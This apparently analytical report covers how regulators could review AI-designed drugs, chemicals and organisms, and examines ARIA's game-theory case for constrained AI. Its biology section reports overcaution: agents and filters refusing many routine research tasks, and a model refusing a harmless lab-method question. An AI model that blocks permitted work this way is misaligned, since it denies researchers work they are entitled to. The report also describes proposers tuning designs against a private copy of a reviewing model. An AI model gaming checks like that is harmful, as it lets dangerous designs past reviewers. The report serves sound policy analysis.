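In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA an application. If the FDA does nothing, the trial may begin 30 days after it receives the application, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). The drug is then exempt from the usual approval before marketing, and the company may ship it, according to eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the current text of the regulations. The FDA can instead put the trial on hold, as it did with about 9 per cent of the applications it received in 2013. When it explained these procedures in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), the FDA acknowledged that the process "gives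 reviewers little time to decide".

The 30 days are a small part of the total time. Nguyen writes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that more than a year passes on average between a company's first meeting with the FDA about an application and the application itself, so the company does most of the verification before the 30 days begin. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot programme to speed up first trials in people, which pairs developers with expert advisers and lets them submit an application in parts (FDA, 2026). Under the proposal, as described in RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, outside institutions would help companies develop and review their trial plans. That may save time, but an institution that helped write a plan is not the best one to find its faults.

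Until 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped about 80 per cent of new industrial chemicals from further review and let them go on sale. Congress then required an explicit decision on every one, so a new chemical now cannot go on sale until the EPA decides. The change increased the agency's workload about fivefold, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

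The EPA nominally has 90 days to review a new chemical, extendable to 180, but many chemicals wait much longer. On 28 May 2026 it had 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council lobbies for chemical companies and wants faster approvals, but lawyers who follow the programme report a similar backlog. In *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, Duvall and Carra (2026) counted 571 pending submissions of all kinds on 1 June, down from 584 in January. At that rate, the backlog would take another 18 years to clear.

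The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the EPA completed 135 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before, and that the average review took several years. The firm considers it promising that the EPA took less than six months on average to decide on 18 chemicals submitted during the 2025 fiscal year. But any review that started and finished within one year had to be quick, so we can infer little about the rest from those 18.

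The EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright, and for most applicants the main obstacle is the wait for a review. Between June 2016 and April 2025 the agency completed 2,267 full reviews. It allowed 777 chemicals to be sold without restrictions and 1,001 with them. Companies withdrew another 466, perhaps in some cases because they expected a refusal. The agency blocked only 23, either permanently or until the company supplied more data, and a court later threw out nine of those orders.

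Since September 2025 the EPA has prioritised chemicals for data centres. This doesn't add reviewers, so other applicants wait longer. The agency also faces complaints that it approves too much. In August 2026 two campaign groups went to court over its approval of two new chemicals for making computer chips (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### A signature for every strand of DNA

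Omohundro proposes that DNA synthesisers should make only sequences signed by an authority. The machine would enforce the rule automatically, and each signature would be an exception.

In *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Srimokla and Petrie (2026) set out a preliminary design in which a secure processor inside the machine requests a fresh signature from the regulator before every run, and the machine won't start without one. Laboratories without a network connection can store a few signatures in advance, each for one sequence and with an expiry date. Several regulators might have to sign, so that a thief with one stolen key couldn't approve anything. The design is meant to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams, but Srimokla and Petrie say it wouldn't stop a well-resourced state or anyone able to build a synthesiser from scratch.

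The machine can check a signature almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which sequences to sign. In Srimokla and Petrie's design, the regulator signs a sequence once software finds no match for it in a database of known hazards, though the regulator can also ask for other checks, such as proof of the operator's identity. This reverses the default-deny rule, because a sequence is acceptable unless it resembles something dangerous. The approach works well for smallpox but less well for sequences that resemble nothing in the database, and current screening tools have known weaknesses with AI-designed sequences.

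Beyond export controls, no law yet requires anyone to screen what a benchtop synthesiser makes, although a US Senate bill of January 2026 and an EU proposal of December 2025 have started to address the gap.

| Route | Official limit | Time in practice | If reviewers don't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | 30 days, after a year or more of preparation | The trial may start |
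| New industrial chemical | 90 days | Often more than a year | The chemical waits |
| Signed DNA synthesis | None yet | Only a design so far | The machine doesn't run |

### The burden-shifting objection

The case against exceptions begins with the reason people adopt the coarse rule, which is that nobody can verify the fine-scale effects of a new molecule. A reviewer must know those effects to judge that a particular new molecule is acceptable. Reviewers who can't determine them are only guessing when they approve an exception, and if they can, they could have checked the molecules directly without the rule.

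The objection succeeds if "verify" means, as it does in the guaranteed safe AI scheme, proving from a world model that harm is extremely unlikely. No reviewer can supply such a proof for a new antibiotic. But people also verify things by testing them, and drug regulators rely on tests rather than such proofs. Nobody can deduce a molecule's effect on the liver from its structure, but a team with funding, a few years and volunteers can learn a good deal about one molecule by testing it.

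The other half of the dilemma is weaker still. Reviewers who can study one molecule for five years can't necessarily check the thousands that a robotic laboratory might make in a week. A sealed laboratory could make a million compounds and destroy all but the best, without anyone needing to know how the others affect the liver. If a full safety study costs $10 million, studying the best compound is affordable, but studying all of them would cost $10 trillion. The coarse rule covers the whole million at little cost, so reviewers can concentrate on the compound that is kept.

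Approved exceptions greatly reduce the number of studies, but they don't make the remaining ones any easier. The reduction depends on proposers sending reviewers only a few proposals.

### Capping the dose

A reviewer can sometimes approve a substance with unknown effects by limiting how much of it anyone receives. One such limit is the *threshold of toxicological concern*, a daily intake that toxicologists judge acceptable for an untested chemical.

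They derived the main thresholds from animal studies of 613 chemicals, which they sorted into three classes by structure. In each class they found the daily dose at which about 95 per cent of the chemicals had caused no observed harm, and divided it by 100. For an adult weighing 60 kilograms, this gives

- 1,800 micrograms a day for the class with the least worrying structures,
- 540 for the middle class,
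- 90 for the most worrying class.

The limit falls to 0.15 micrograms a day if the chemical's structure suggests that it could damage DNA. Drug regulators normally accept 1.5 micrograms a day of such an impurity in a medicine taken for life, because they estimate that this dose would cause at most about one extra cancer per 100,000 people.

The manufacturer that wanted a faster production line could use these figures. Suppose its tablets contain 320 milligrams of the drug, patients take one a day, and the new process leaves three parts per million of an unfamiliar by-product. Each patient then swallows about 1 microgram of the by-product a day, which is under the limit even for substances that damage DNA. A reviewer could allow the change without any animal studies.

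The reviewer would still have to know roughly what the by-product is, because regulators exclude a few unusually potent chemical families from the general limits. One of these families includes NDMA, the contaminant in the recalled valsartan, which has a limit of about 0.1 micrograms a day. Somebody must therefore measure the amount of by-product and identify its family, and chemists in a sealed laboratory can do both.

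The thresholds are less reassuring for molecules designed to be potent, because they are based on statistics for a broad range of existing chemicals. An AI system that searches for strong effects at small doses is looking for exceptions to those statistics. Some existing drugs already act at unusually low doses. Doctors inject about 100 micrograms of fentanyl to relieve severe pain, which is close to the daily threshold for the most worrying class of chemicals.

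Drug developers cap exposure in a different way with *microdose trials*. Each volunteer receives at most 100 micrograms of a new drug, and no more than a hundredth of the dose expected to have any effect. Researchers then track the drug through the body with sensitive instruments. If the antibiotic's normal dose were 500 milligrams, the largest microdose would be one 5,000th of that, and ten volunteers would carry at most one milligram out of the building in total.

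A microdose trial could show whether the antibiotic reaches the lungs and how long it stays there. It couldn't show whether the drug cures pneumonia or whether a full dose is safe, because the trial stays safe by using a dose too small to cure the infection or cause harm.

Microdosing also depends on estimating which dose would have an effect. For proteins, whose molecules are much heavier, the cap is 30 nanomoles, or about 4.5 milligrams of an antibody like TGN1412. The London volunteers received about 7 milligrams or more, and all suffered organ failure. The cap alone would therefore have allowed more than half of that dose, and the team had also badly misjudged how much would have an effect.

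American chemicals law has a much larger cap. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA is supposed to review in 30 days, though a backlog built up here too. The agency granted 1,966 of the 2,499 exemption requests of all kinds that it completed between June 2016 and April 2025. The American Chemistry Council lists additives for battery electrolytes among the typical uses. Ten thousand kilograms is enough for 20,000 cars a year if each battery needs half a kilogram of a new additive, but only 200 if the whole electrolyte is new and each car needs 50 kilograms.

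Some toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things don't qualify for this exemption. A yearly cap does little to limit exposure to a substance that never breaks down, because everything released over 30 years would still be in the environment.

Caps fail completely for anything that replicates. A hundred micrograms of bacteria is around 100 million cells. Even if only one cell escapes, after t days there are

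N = 2^(t/d)

cells, where d is the number of days the population takes to double. If it doubles once a day, one cell becomes more than a billion in 30 days. The size of the release then has almost no bearing on how many people it eventually reaches. The growth stops when the bacteria run out of food or something kills them, which depends on the ecology that nobody could model in the first place.

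Reviewers therefore need evidence that a living thing can't survive outside before they approve it. Even under NIH's 1970s limit, which allowed one cell in 100 million to keep the foreign DNA, a microdose of bacteria could leave about one such cell.

### Small releases first

A reviewer doesn't have to decide in one step whether a drug is safe for everybody. Each stage only has to justify the next.

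Suppose doctors give a new drug to larger and larger groups and see no serious injuries. If n people have taken it, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious injury is below 3/n.

| Next group | Highest plausible injury rate, from earlier groups | Injuries that rate would cause |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 people | Unknown | Up to 100 |
| Next 300 | 3 per cent | 9 |
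| Next 3,000 | 0.75 per cent | About 23 |
| Next 1,000,000 | 0.09 per cent | About 880 |

Nobody has verified the drug's fine-scale effects at any point in this table. The doctors have only made sure that an unexpected side effect would hurt tens of people rather than a million. The possible harm never reaches zero, and it grows again when the drug goes on general sale, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

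The method depends on injuries showing up before the next stage begins. A drug that causes cancer after 20 years would pass every stage, and so would one that harms something the doctors aren't watching, as diclofenac harmed vultures.

A staged release also helps more if the people in charge can undo it. A patient can stop taking a tablet, and most drugs leave the body within days or weeks, though any injury they caused may remain. A battery maker can recall cells by serial number, apart from those already in scrapyards. Nobody can recall a stable compound from a river, and an organism may spread too quickly for there to be a second stage.

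### Ten harmful proposals in ten thousand

Even good reviewers make mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of proposals. On average,

harmful approvals = N × h × (1 − c)

N is the number of proposals, h is the share that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful ones that review catches.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposals are harmful and review catches 99 per cent of them. On average 0.1 harmful proposals get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. If AI multiplies the number of proposals by ten and nothing else changes, the average rises to 1 and the chance of at least one to 63 per cent. To bring the average back to 0.1, review would have to catch 99.9 per cent.

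How much bad approvals matter depends on the harm they could do. Thousands of useful products would justify even ten bad approvals if the typical one gave some patients a rash, but a one-in-ten chance of a single bad approval is far too high if it could start a pandemic.

Greater caution also blocks harmless work. If the same reviewers refuse 5 per cent of the harmless proposals, they reject about 500 of them while stopping ten harmful ones.

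### Ninety-nine cases a month

More proposals also mean longer waits. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of work and wait their turn. The average time from arrival to decision, in months, is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in cases per month. For reviewers who can handle 100 a month:

| Arrivals per month | Average time to a decision |
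|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 month, about three days |
| 99 | 1 month |
| 99.9 | 10 months |
| More than 100 | Grows without limit |

The wait is ten times as long at 99 arrivals a month as at 90, though the reviewers have only a tenth more work. At 120 arrivals, the backlog would grow by 240 cases a year. Losing staff also lengthens the wait, which would double if the capacity in the first row fell from 100 to 95.

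This is a real risk for drug review. The FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI makes many more molecules ready for human trials, the 30-day rule will prevent a queue only if reviewers read each application faster or put more trials on hold.

Reviewing proposals faster can be dangerous. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers who used to receive 10,000 proposals now receive 100,000. If they spend a tenth as long on each and catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones instead of 99, they let through ten on average, 100 times as many as before. An agency that must explicitly approve each case can avoid this, but it then builds up a backlog like the EPA's.

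### arXiv's two papers a month

Scientists are already producing papers faster than volunteers can screen them. arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before journals review them, relies on volunteer moderators to check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month.

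Since October, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI. She says AI is contributing to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier.

arXiv's moderators don't repeat the experiments or certify that a paper is right. If AI-assisted writing can strain a check that light, a safety review that takes months per case will be in trouble much sooner.

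Avasthi (2026) objects that, under arXiv's cap, the amount of science entering the record each month depends on human bandwidth rather than on how much science people are doing. An exception route would have the same limitation. arXiv could drop its cap and let readers sort out the results, but nobody would want to leave patients to sort out untested drugs for themselves.

A cap on proposals might also do less harm than Avasthi fears. An AI system with 1,000 candidate antibiotics can submit the best two, and if it ranks the candidates well, the hospital loses little. She notes that rejected submissions count towards arXiv's limit. If rejected drug proposals also counted towards a cap, proposers would have a reason to look for faults before submitting.

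### AI on the reviewers' side

Regulators already use AI to read faster. In mid-2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a chatbot for its staff. By December, according to the FDA, more than 70 per cent of staff used it voluntarily. The agency was then adding AI agents for tasks such as pre-market reviews and the checking of reviews. Some early users complained that Elsa invented studies.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) describes a newer version of Elsa, connected to a platform that combines more than 40 of the FDA's data sources and systems. The US health secretary told Congress in April 2026 that over 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. FDA officials said that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they didn't rule it out for the future. The plans have since become less certain. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will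 that change?* (2026) reports that the commissioner who promoted Elsa and the agency's chief AI officer have both left.

*EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes the plan of the EPA, which started later, for an "AI Chemist Assistant" to help with new chemicals, along with experts' warnings about poor data and a lack of trust. Agency policy requires a human to verify every AI-generated conclusion, according to EHN's *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews*.

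Human verification limits how much time AI can save. If AI instantly did 80 per cent of the work on each case and people did the rest, reviewers who used to handle 100 cases a month could handle 500. That would clear the EPA's backlog quickly, but reviewers would fall behind if AI also raised the number of proposals from 90 a month to 900.

The reviewers could let AI make the decisions too, but then the main concern would be shared errors rather than speed. A proposer's AI has probably removed every molecule it recognised as toxic, so any toxic ones that remain are those it missed, and a reviewing AI trained on the same data may well miss them too. Suppose the reviewing AI misses two of the ten harmful proposals for this reason and catches 99 per cent of the other eight. On average 2.08 get through, about 20 times the 0.1 expected if its errors were independent of the proposer's.

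Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose each slightly different version of a harmful design has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing review. If the proposer tries 100 versions, the probability that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A proposer with a private copy of the reviewing model can test them all before submitting anything, and the reviewers will see only designs that pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an ordinary search for molecules that score well on the review will also find molecules that the review scores wrongly.

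Experimental results are much harder to game than a model's predictions. A molecule chosen because a model predicts it won't harm the liver may still damage liver cells in a dish. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, want regulators to test any model used to support an approval against real patient outcomes, not only against other models. They also want regulators to see the model's training data, its assumptions and how it can fail. Reviewers could also keep some of their tests secret and count every failed attempt.

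AI is safer when it can only raise objections than when it decides whether to approve exceptions. If people still review everything it passes, its blind spots do no harm unless the reviewers become less careful because of it. Each objection can lead to an experiment, such as a test for a particular breakdown product. This makes reviews more accurate, but it also adds false alarms and human work, so reviewers lose much of the speed they wanted.

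### Who carries the burden

Exceptions nearly remove the problem for the manufacturer's faster production line. The reviewer no longer has to determine what an unfamiliar by-product does in the body, only how much of it there is and which chemical family it belongs to. The electrolyte needs more study, because a crash or fire could release much more than a trace. But robots can burn and crush as many cells as the reviewers require, and the manufacturer can start by using the electrolyte in a few hundred cars.

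For the antibiotic, an approved exception mostly moves the verification burden. Neither the verifier nor the reviewers can prove that a full dose is safe, so the reviewers rely on volunteers to help test it by taking the drug. People have good reasons to accept this arrangement, since the volunteers consent and any unexpected harm would affect few of them. But this is the current system of clinical trials, with the same delays, and it can approve only as many drugs as reviewers, hospitals and volunteers can handle.

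The objection still fully applies to a new organism that can survive outside the lab. Reviewers can't cap the exposure, a small trial may not stay small, and nobody can recall the organism if the reviewers were wrong.

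## Would constrained systems be abandoned for unconstrained ones?

A hospital group that has waited two years for reviewers to approve a new antibiotic could buy one from a laboratory that doesn't follow the rules. If enough customers do the same, the laboratory that follows the rules will close, and its rules will protect nobody. Greenblatt had something like this in mind when he doubted that anyone would accept the drawbacks of Dalrymple's constraints. Dalrymple made disproving the objection one of his programme's aims, and his thesis includes a calculation of when two rivals would both hold back.

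### Two players and two kinds of AI

ARIA (2024) sets out the calculation in an appendix to the programme's founding thesis. Two players, who could be countries or companies, each choose between constrained AI, which has safety guarantees, and unconstrained AI, then race. If both choose the same kind, each has an even chance of winning. A player with constrained AI has a 5 per cent chance against a rival with unconstrained AI.

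The appendix scores each outcome from 0 to 1. A catastrophic accident scores 0 for both players. Without an accident, winning with unconstrained AI scores 1 and losing to it scores 0.1. Winning with constrained AI scores *a*, the value retained over the long run, and losing to it scores 99 per cent of *a*, because the winner is expected to share.

The chance of an accident is 50 per cent if the winner's AI is unconstrained and 0.6 per cent if it is constrained. ARIA chose 50 per cent to represent having no confidence either way, so that figure isn't a forecast.

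Suppose one player constrains its AI and the other doesn't. The unconstrained player wins 95 per cent of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.475 to its average score. The races it loses add about 0.03. If *a* is 66 per cent, the average scores are as follows.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Don't hold back | 0.51 | 0.28 |

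Each player does best by copying the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players hold back and one where neither does. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after two hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

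If *a* were only 40 per cent, the players would face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better with unconstrained AI whatever the rival did, although both would prefer that neither used it. Below about 28 per cent, they wouldn't want a pact against it, because both would score higher in an unconstrained race.

### Thirteen years of nothing

Dalrymple doesn't intend the restriction to last for ever. He hopes that constrained AI will build defences against dangerous AI systems, after which people can safely use AI at full power. The overall retained value is then

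a = a₀(1 − gᵀ) + gᵀ

where a₀ is the retained value during the restriction and T is its length in years. The discount factor g is 1/1.0533, so a pound next year is worth about 95 pence now. ARIA took the 5.33 per cent from the US central bank's interest rate at the time. With a ten-year restriction during which constrained AI delivers 16.9 per cent of the value, *a* comes to 66 per cent, the figure behind the table above.

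To find when a pact is stable, compare what a player gets by keeping it with what it gets by breaking it. Leaving out the small chance that a constrained player wins against an unconstrained one, and the loser's 1 per cent penalty, the player keeps the pact if

a ≥ (1 − accident risk of unconstrained AI) / (1 − accident risk of constrained AI)

With ARIA's risks, that is 0.5/0.994, or 50.3 per cent. Including the details left out raises it to 50.5 per cent.

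| Length of restriction | Least retained value needed during it |
|---|---|
| 13 years or less | None |
| 15 years | 9 per cent |
| 20 years | 23 per cent |
| 30 years | 37 per cent |
| For ever | 51 per cent |

On these assumptions, the players would keep the pact even if constrained AI did no science for 13 years. Dalrymple thought people in 2024 expected a restriction of about 30 years at 3 per cent of the value, which makes *a* 23 per cent, too low even for a pact to be worth having. He hoped a successful programme would change that expectation to 13 years at 6 per cent, which makes *a* 54 per cent, just high enough.

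Most of the improvement comes from shortening the restriction. At 3 per cent of the value, cutting it from 30 years to 13 is enough by itself. If it stays at 30 years, making constrained AI ten times as useful isn't enough, because *a* reaches only 45 per cent.

The thesis also states a target of under 15 years and over 5 per cent. A pact would narrowly fail at 15 years and 5 per cent, but would hold at 14 years. The text description of the thesis's chart is misleading because it limits the cooperative region to cases that are both under about 14 years and above 50 per cent of the value. Under the appendix's equations, meeting either limit is roughly enough.

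The usefulness of constrained science matters a great deal if the rule is permanent. A no-novel-release rule that applied to everyone forever would forbid every new medicine, electrolyte and plastic, and would still have to preserve more than half of AI's value. A permanent rule on only the AI system's own laboratory might meet that threshold, because people outside the laboratory could still use its designs.

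### What the players must believe

The 13-year result depends heavily on ARIA's other numbers. The table shows how long constrained AI could deliver nothing before a player would break the pact, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | *a* needed | Longest restriction with no output |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's own | 51 per cent | 13 years |
| Unconstrained AI has a 25 per cent accident risk | 76 per cent | 5 years |
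| Unconstrained AI has a 10 per cent accident risk | 91 per cent | Under 2 years |
| The winner of a constrained race keeps most of the gains, leaving the loser a tenth | 88 per cent | 2.5 years |
| Discount rate of 10 per cent | 51 per cent | 7 years |
| Discount rate of 1 per cent | 51 per cent | 69 years |

Whether a player keeps the pact depends most on how likely it thinks an accident is. Even with ten years at 16.9 per cent, it will keep the pact only if it thinks unconstrained AI has at least a 34 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people who take the danger seriously would put the chance lower. A government that puts it at 10 per cent has a strong reason to cheat. Evidence that constrained AI is useful wouldn't do much to change its mind, though evidence that unconstrained AI is dangerous might.

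The discount rate is also debatable. The central bank's rate applies to very safe overnight loans, but investors in a risky start-up want much more than 5 per cent a year. A higher rate would shorten the longest restriction with no output. However, ARIA's formula is based on AI being equally valuable every year. If its value grew by 3 per cent a year, the early years would matter less, and the longest such restriction would be about 30 years.

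A stable pact also requires trust, because a player that holds back alone scores only 0.08. Based on the scores in ARIA's table, each player must be at least 57 per cent sure that the other will hold back. In the 13-year case, which only just passes, each must be 87 per cent sure.

More players would make this harder. Suppose one cheat would ruin the pact, the scores stay the same, and each rival independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying. A player with ten rivals can then be 60 per cent sure that all of them will comply, which is barely enough. With 20 rivals, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Dozens of organisations can already train capable AI, so the real problem is harder than ARIA's two-player version.

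The end date has to be believable too. If players come to expect that a 13-year restriction at 6 per cent will last 20 years, *a* drops from 54 to 39 per cent and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A firm date has the opposite effect, because the temptation to cheat shrinks as the end approaches. But nobody knows how to build the defences, so a firm date for finishing them can't be set.

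The kind of game can also depend on which decision people are modelling. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of nuclear weapons. Building them may be a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them can be a stag hunt, since both sides expect to lose in a nuclear war and would rather avoid one. Similarly, rival AI companies might race to train a system but still agree not to connect it to a chemical plant.

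### ARIA's change of course

The programme was supposed to produce evidence on whether constrained systems could compete. A machine-learning team would train a controller that had proven safety limits and outperformed ordinary controllers in simulation. Other teams would get an organisation to use such a system in its daily operations, which would have directly tested whether anyone wanted one.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in November 2025, shortly before it was due to choose a team, and moved £18 million to verification tools. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have chosen no team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway.

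This reason doesn't suggest that people will abandon constrained systems. If general-purpose AI can write the models and find the proofs, constrained systems should become cheaper to build, and the restricted period might shorten.

The other reason given in Ammann's May 2026 thesis is that international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. This directly affects the game, because a pact is only worth joining if others join. The reason is one well-placed team's judgement rather than a measurement, and governments could change their minds after a serious accident. Still, ARIA had a strong interest in believing the opposite, which makes the judgement more credible.

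ARIA's programme page also explains why the second round of physical applications was dropped. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk "dual-use" AI, which could do both great good and great harm, openly available. ARIA says rapid progress has proved this assumption false. A safer way to use powerful AI is much harder to sell when customers can already get a similar model through an ordinary chat window.

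So ARIA did not try constrained systems on the market and find that nobody wanted them. It stopped before the main test.

### Biologists and blocked questions

There is better evidence from biology, where AI companies already accept large losses of usefulness for safety. Their safeguards restrict information, unlike the three laboratory rules, which let a sealed laboratory send out any design. But the safeguards are similarly crude, and they show what customers do when a cautious system refuses to help.

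According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, detects biology questions and sends them to Opus 5, a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier so that it diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology questions. It still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development.

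Anthropic blocked so much because it thought Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and because harmful requests can resemble ordinary research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The crude block also had a commercial advantage, since a strict rule for one field let Anthropic sell the model in all the others, while waiting for a more precise block would have delayed it for everyone by weeks or months.

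Refusals by AI agents can hinder biologists' routine work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

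LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* attributes this to the wording of the tasks. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious terms. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, filters around the model blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4 per cent. Because the hazardous tasks were designed to be hard to spot, the filters would probably perform better against a careless attacker than this comparison suggests, but the refusals would still hinder routine work.

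If one model refuses a biologist's question, the biologist can try another. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on questions they should decline, and their refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points. Some alternatives are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer can't block questions asked of a private copy.

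*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes one such switch. The author wanted a report on a method that uses a soap-like chemical and an enzyme to remove human DNA from patient samples, so that the microbes causing an infection are easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist then graded the answers from the models that responded.

| Model | Open weights | Grade | Cost |
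|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 85 per cent | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 85 per cent | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 75 per cent | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Refused | About half of DeepSeek's |

This was one question with one judge, and Kimi K3 scored only 75 per cent at a lower effort setting. But the researcher lost no quality by switching and saved money. For everyday work of this kind, the refusal probably didn't protect anyone either, because the answer was available for five cents.

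Users frustrated by safety restrictions don't always switch to an unconstrained system. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains about slow safety checks and plans to return to Claude, whose refusals had annoyed the other biologists. Forum complaints can't show how many people switch, but they suggest that some customers move between cautious companies. This puts pressure on each company to reduce false alarms without making its safeguards pointless.

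### Permission for the biologist

AI companies have responded by checking who is asking and relaxing safeguards for approved users, rather than approving each question.

Anthropic offers a verification programme for life scientists. Anthropic's strongest model for biology research, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organisations. When it announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for academic scientists, Anthropic kept biologists and chemists on its Opus-class models and said it was working with the US government on an access programme for stronger models.

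OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for details of their organisation and planned work. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists laboratories at US universities and companies with business contracts as eligible to apply for access to OpenAI's most capable biology model.

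Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains why verifying users could work better than filtering. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise might come from a vaccine designer or from somebody planning an attack. An attacker can invent a good reason for asking, but a university's confirmation that the person works there is much harder to fake.

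Vetted access gives established institutions a reason to keep using constrained systems. A drug company with access to Mythos 5.2 has a stronger model than the public can use, so it doesn't need to look for a less cautious supplier. If the best systems remain available only to people who accept the rules, accepting those rules is a competitive advantage.

Trusted access works less well for people without an institution behind them. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user complains that OpenAI's tools have started to block routine jobs such as debugging code, and that trusted access seems to be limited to the US or hard for individuals to get. Researchers who pay for their own accounts have the most reason to download an open-weight model. If they switch, the companies can no longer notice whether one of them is planning something dangerous.

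Wybitul concedes that false alarms might require companies to coordinate adoption across the industry. This is a smaller version of ARIA's game. A biologist would put up with the paperwork if every company checked credentials, but a company that checks alone may lose customers to those that don't.

### If rivals drop their safeguards

Companies have prepared for that possibility in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

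Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, reasoning that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk if a rival was already creating a serious one. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether other developers did.

These clauses suit a stag hunt, in which holding back alone is the worst choice. They may also make it easier for a company to promise strict safeguards, since it can get out of the promise if others cheat. But they could set off a chain reaction, in which one careless developer gives a second an excuse to loosen its safeguards, and the two together give the rest a stronger excuse. Each company could also argue that one more unsafe system adds little risk, although the total risk could be large.

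So far, the leading companies have accepted some delay. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A delay of weeks is easier to accept than the 10 or 13 years in ARIA's game, and a company with many customers can wait longer than one running out of money.

### Early drug trials in Australia and China

Drug developers can already choose between stricter and looser rules for first trials in people. In Australia, a company can usually start an early trial once an ethics committee approves it and the company notifies the national regulator, which doesn't normally assess the data itself. Small companies can also claim a refund of 43.5 per cent of eligible research spending, or up to A$1.74 million on a trial costing A$4 million.

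China has sped up its approval of clinical trials. Since 2018, a company has been allowed to begin a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 China shortened this to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. The data firm GlobalData counted more than 7,100 clinical trials registered in China in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the United States.

Those totals include late trials as well as early ones, and many of the Chinese trials are of drugs that Chinese companies developed at home, so they don't show that 1,000 trials left America. China also has many patients and lower costs, so a company might go there even if the rules were identical. Still, speed is clearly part of the attraction, and if a country banned first doses of AI-designed drugs, its companies would probably test them elsewhere.

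But a company that moves its first trial abroad must still follow American drug law if it wants to sell in America. The FDA accepts foreign trials only if they meet its standards, and it can ask for more. Insilico tested rentosertib in China and would still need FDA approval to sell it to American patients. Rules about what may enter a large market are therefore much harder to avoid than rules about where research happens. European law, for example, kept most genetically modified crops out of European fields but let them in as animal feed.

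A containment rule in one country could lead an AI laboratory to move its robots to another. A no-novel-release rule that also covered imports would still apply to whatever the robots made there.

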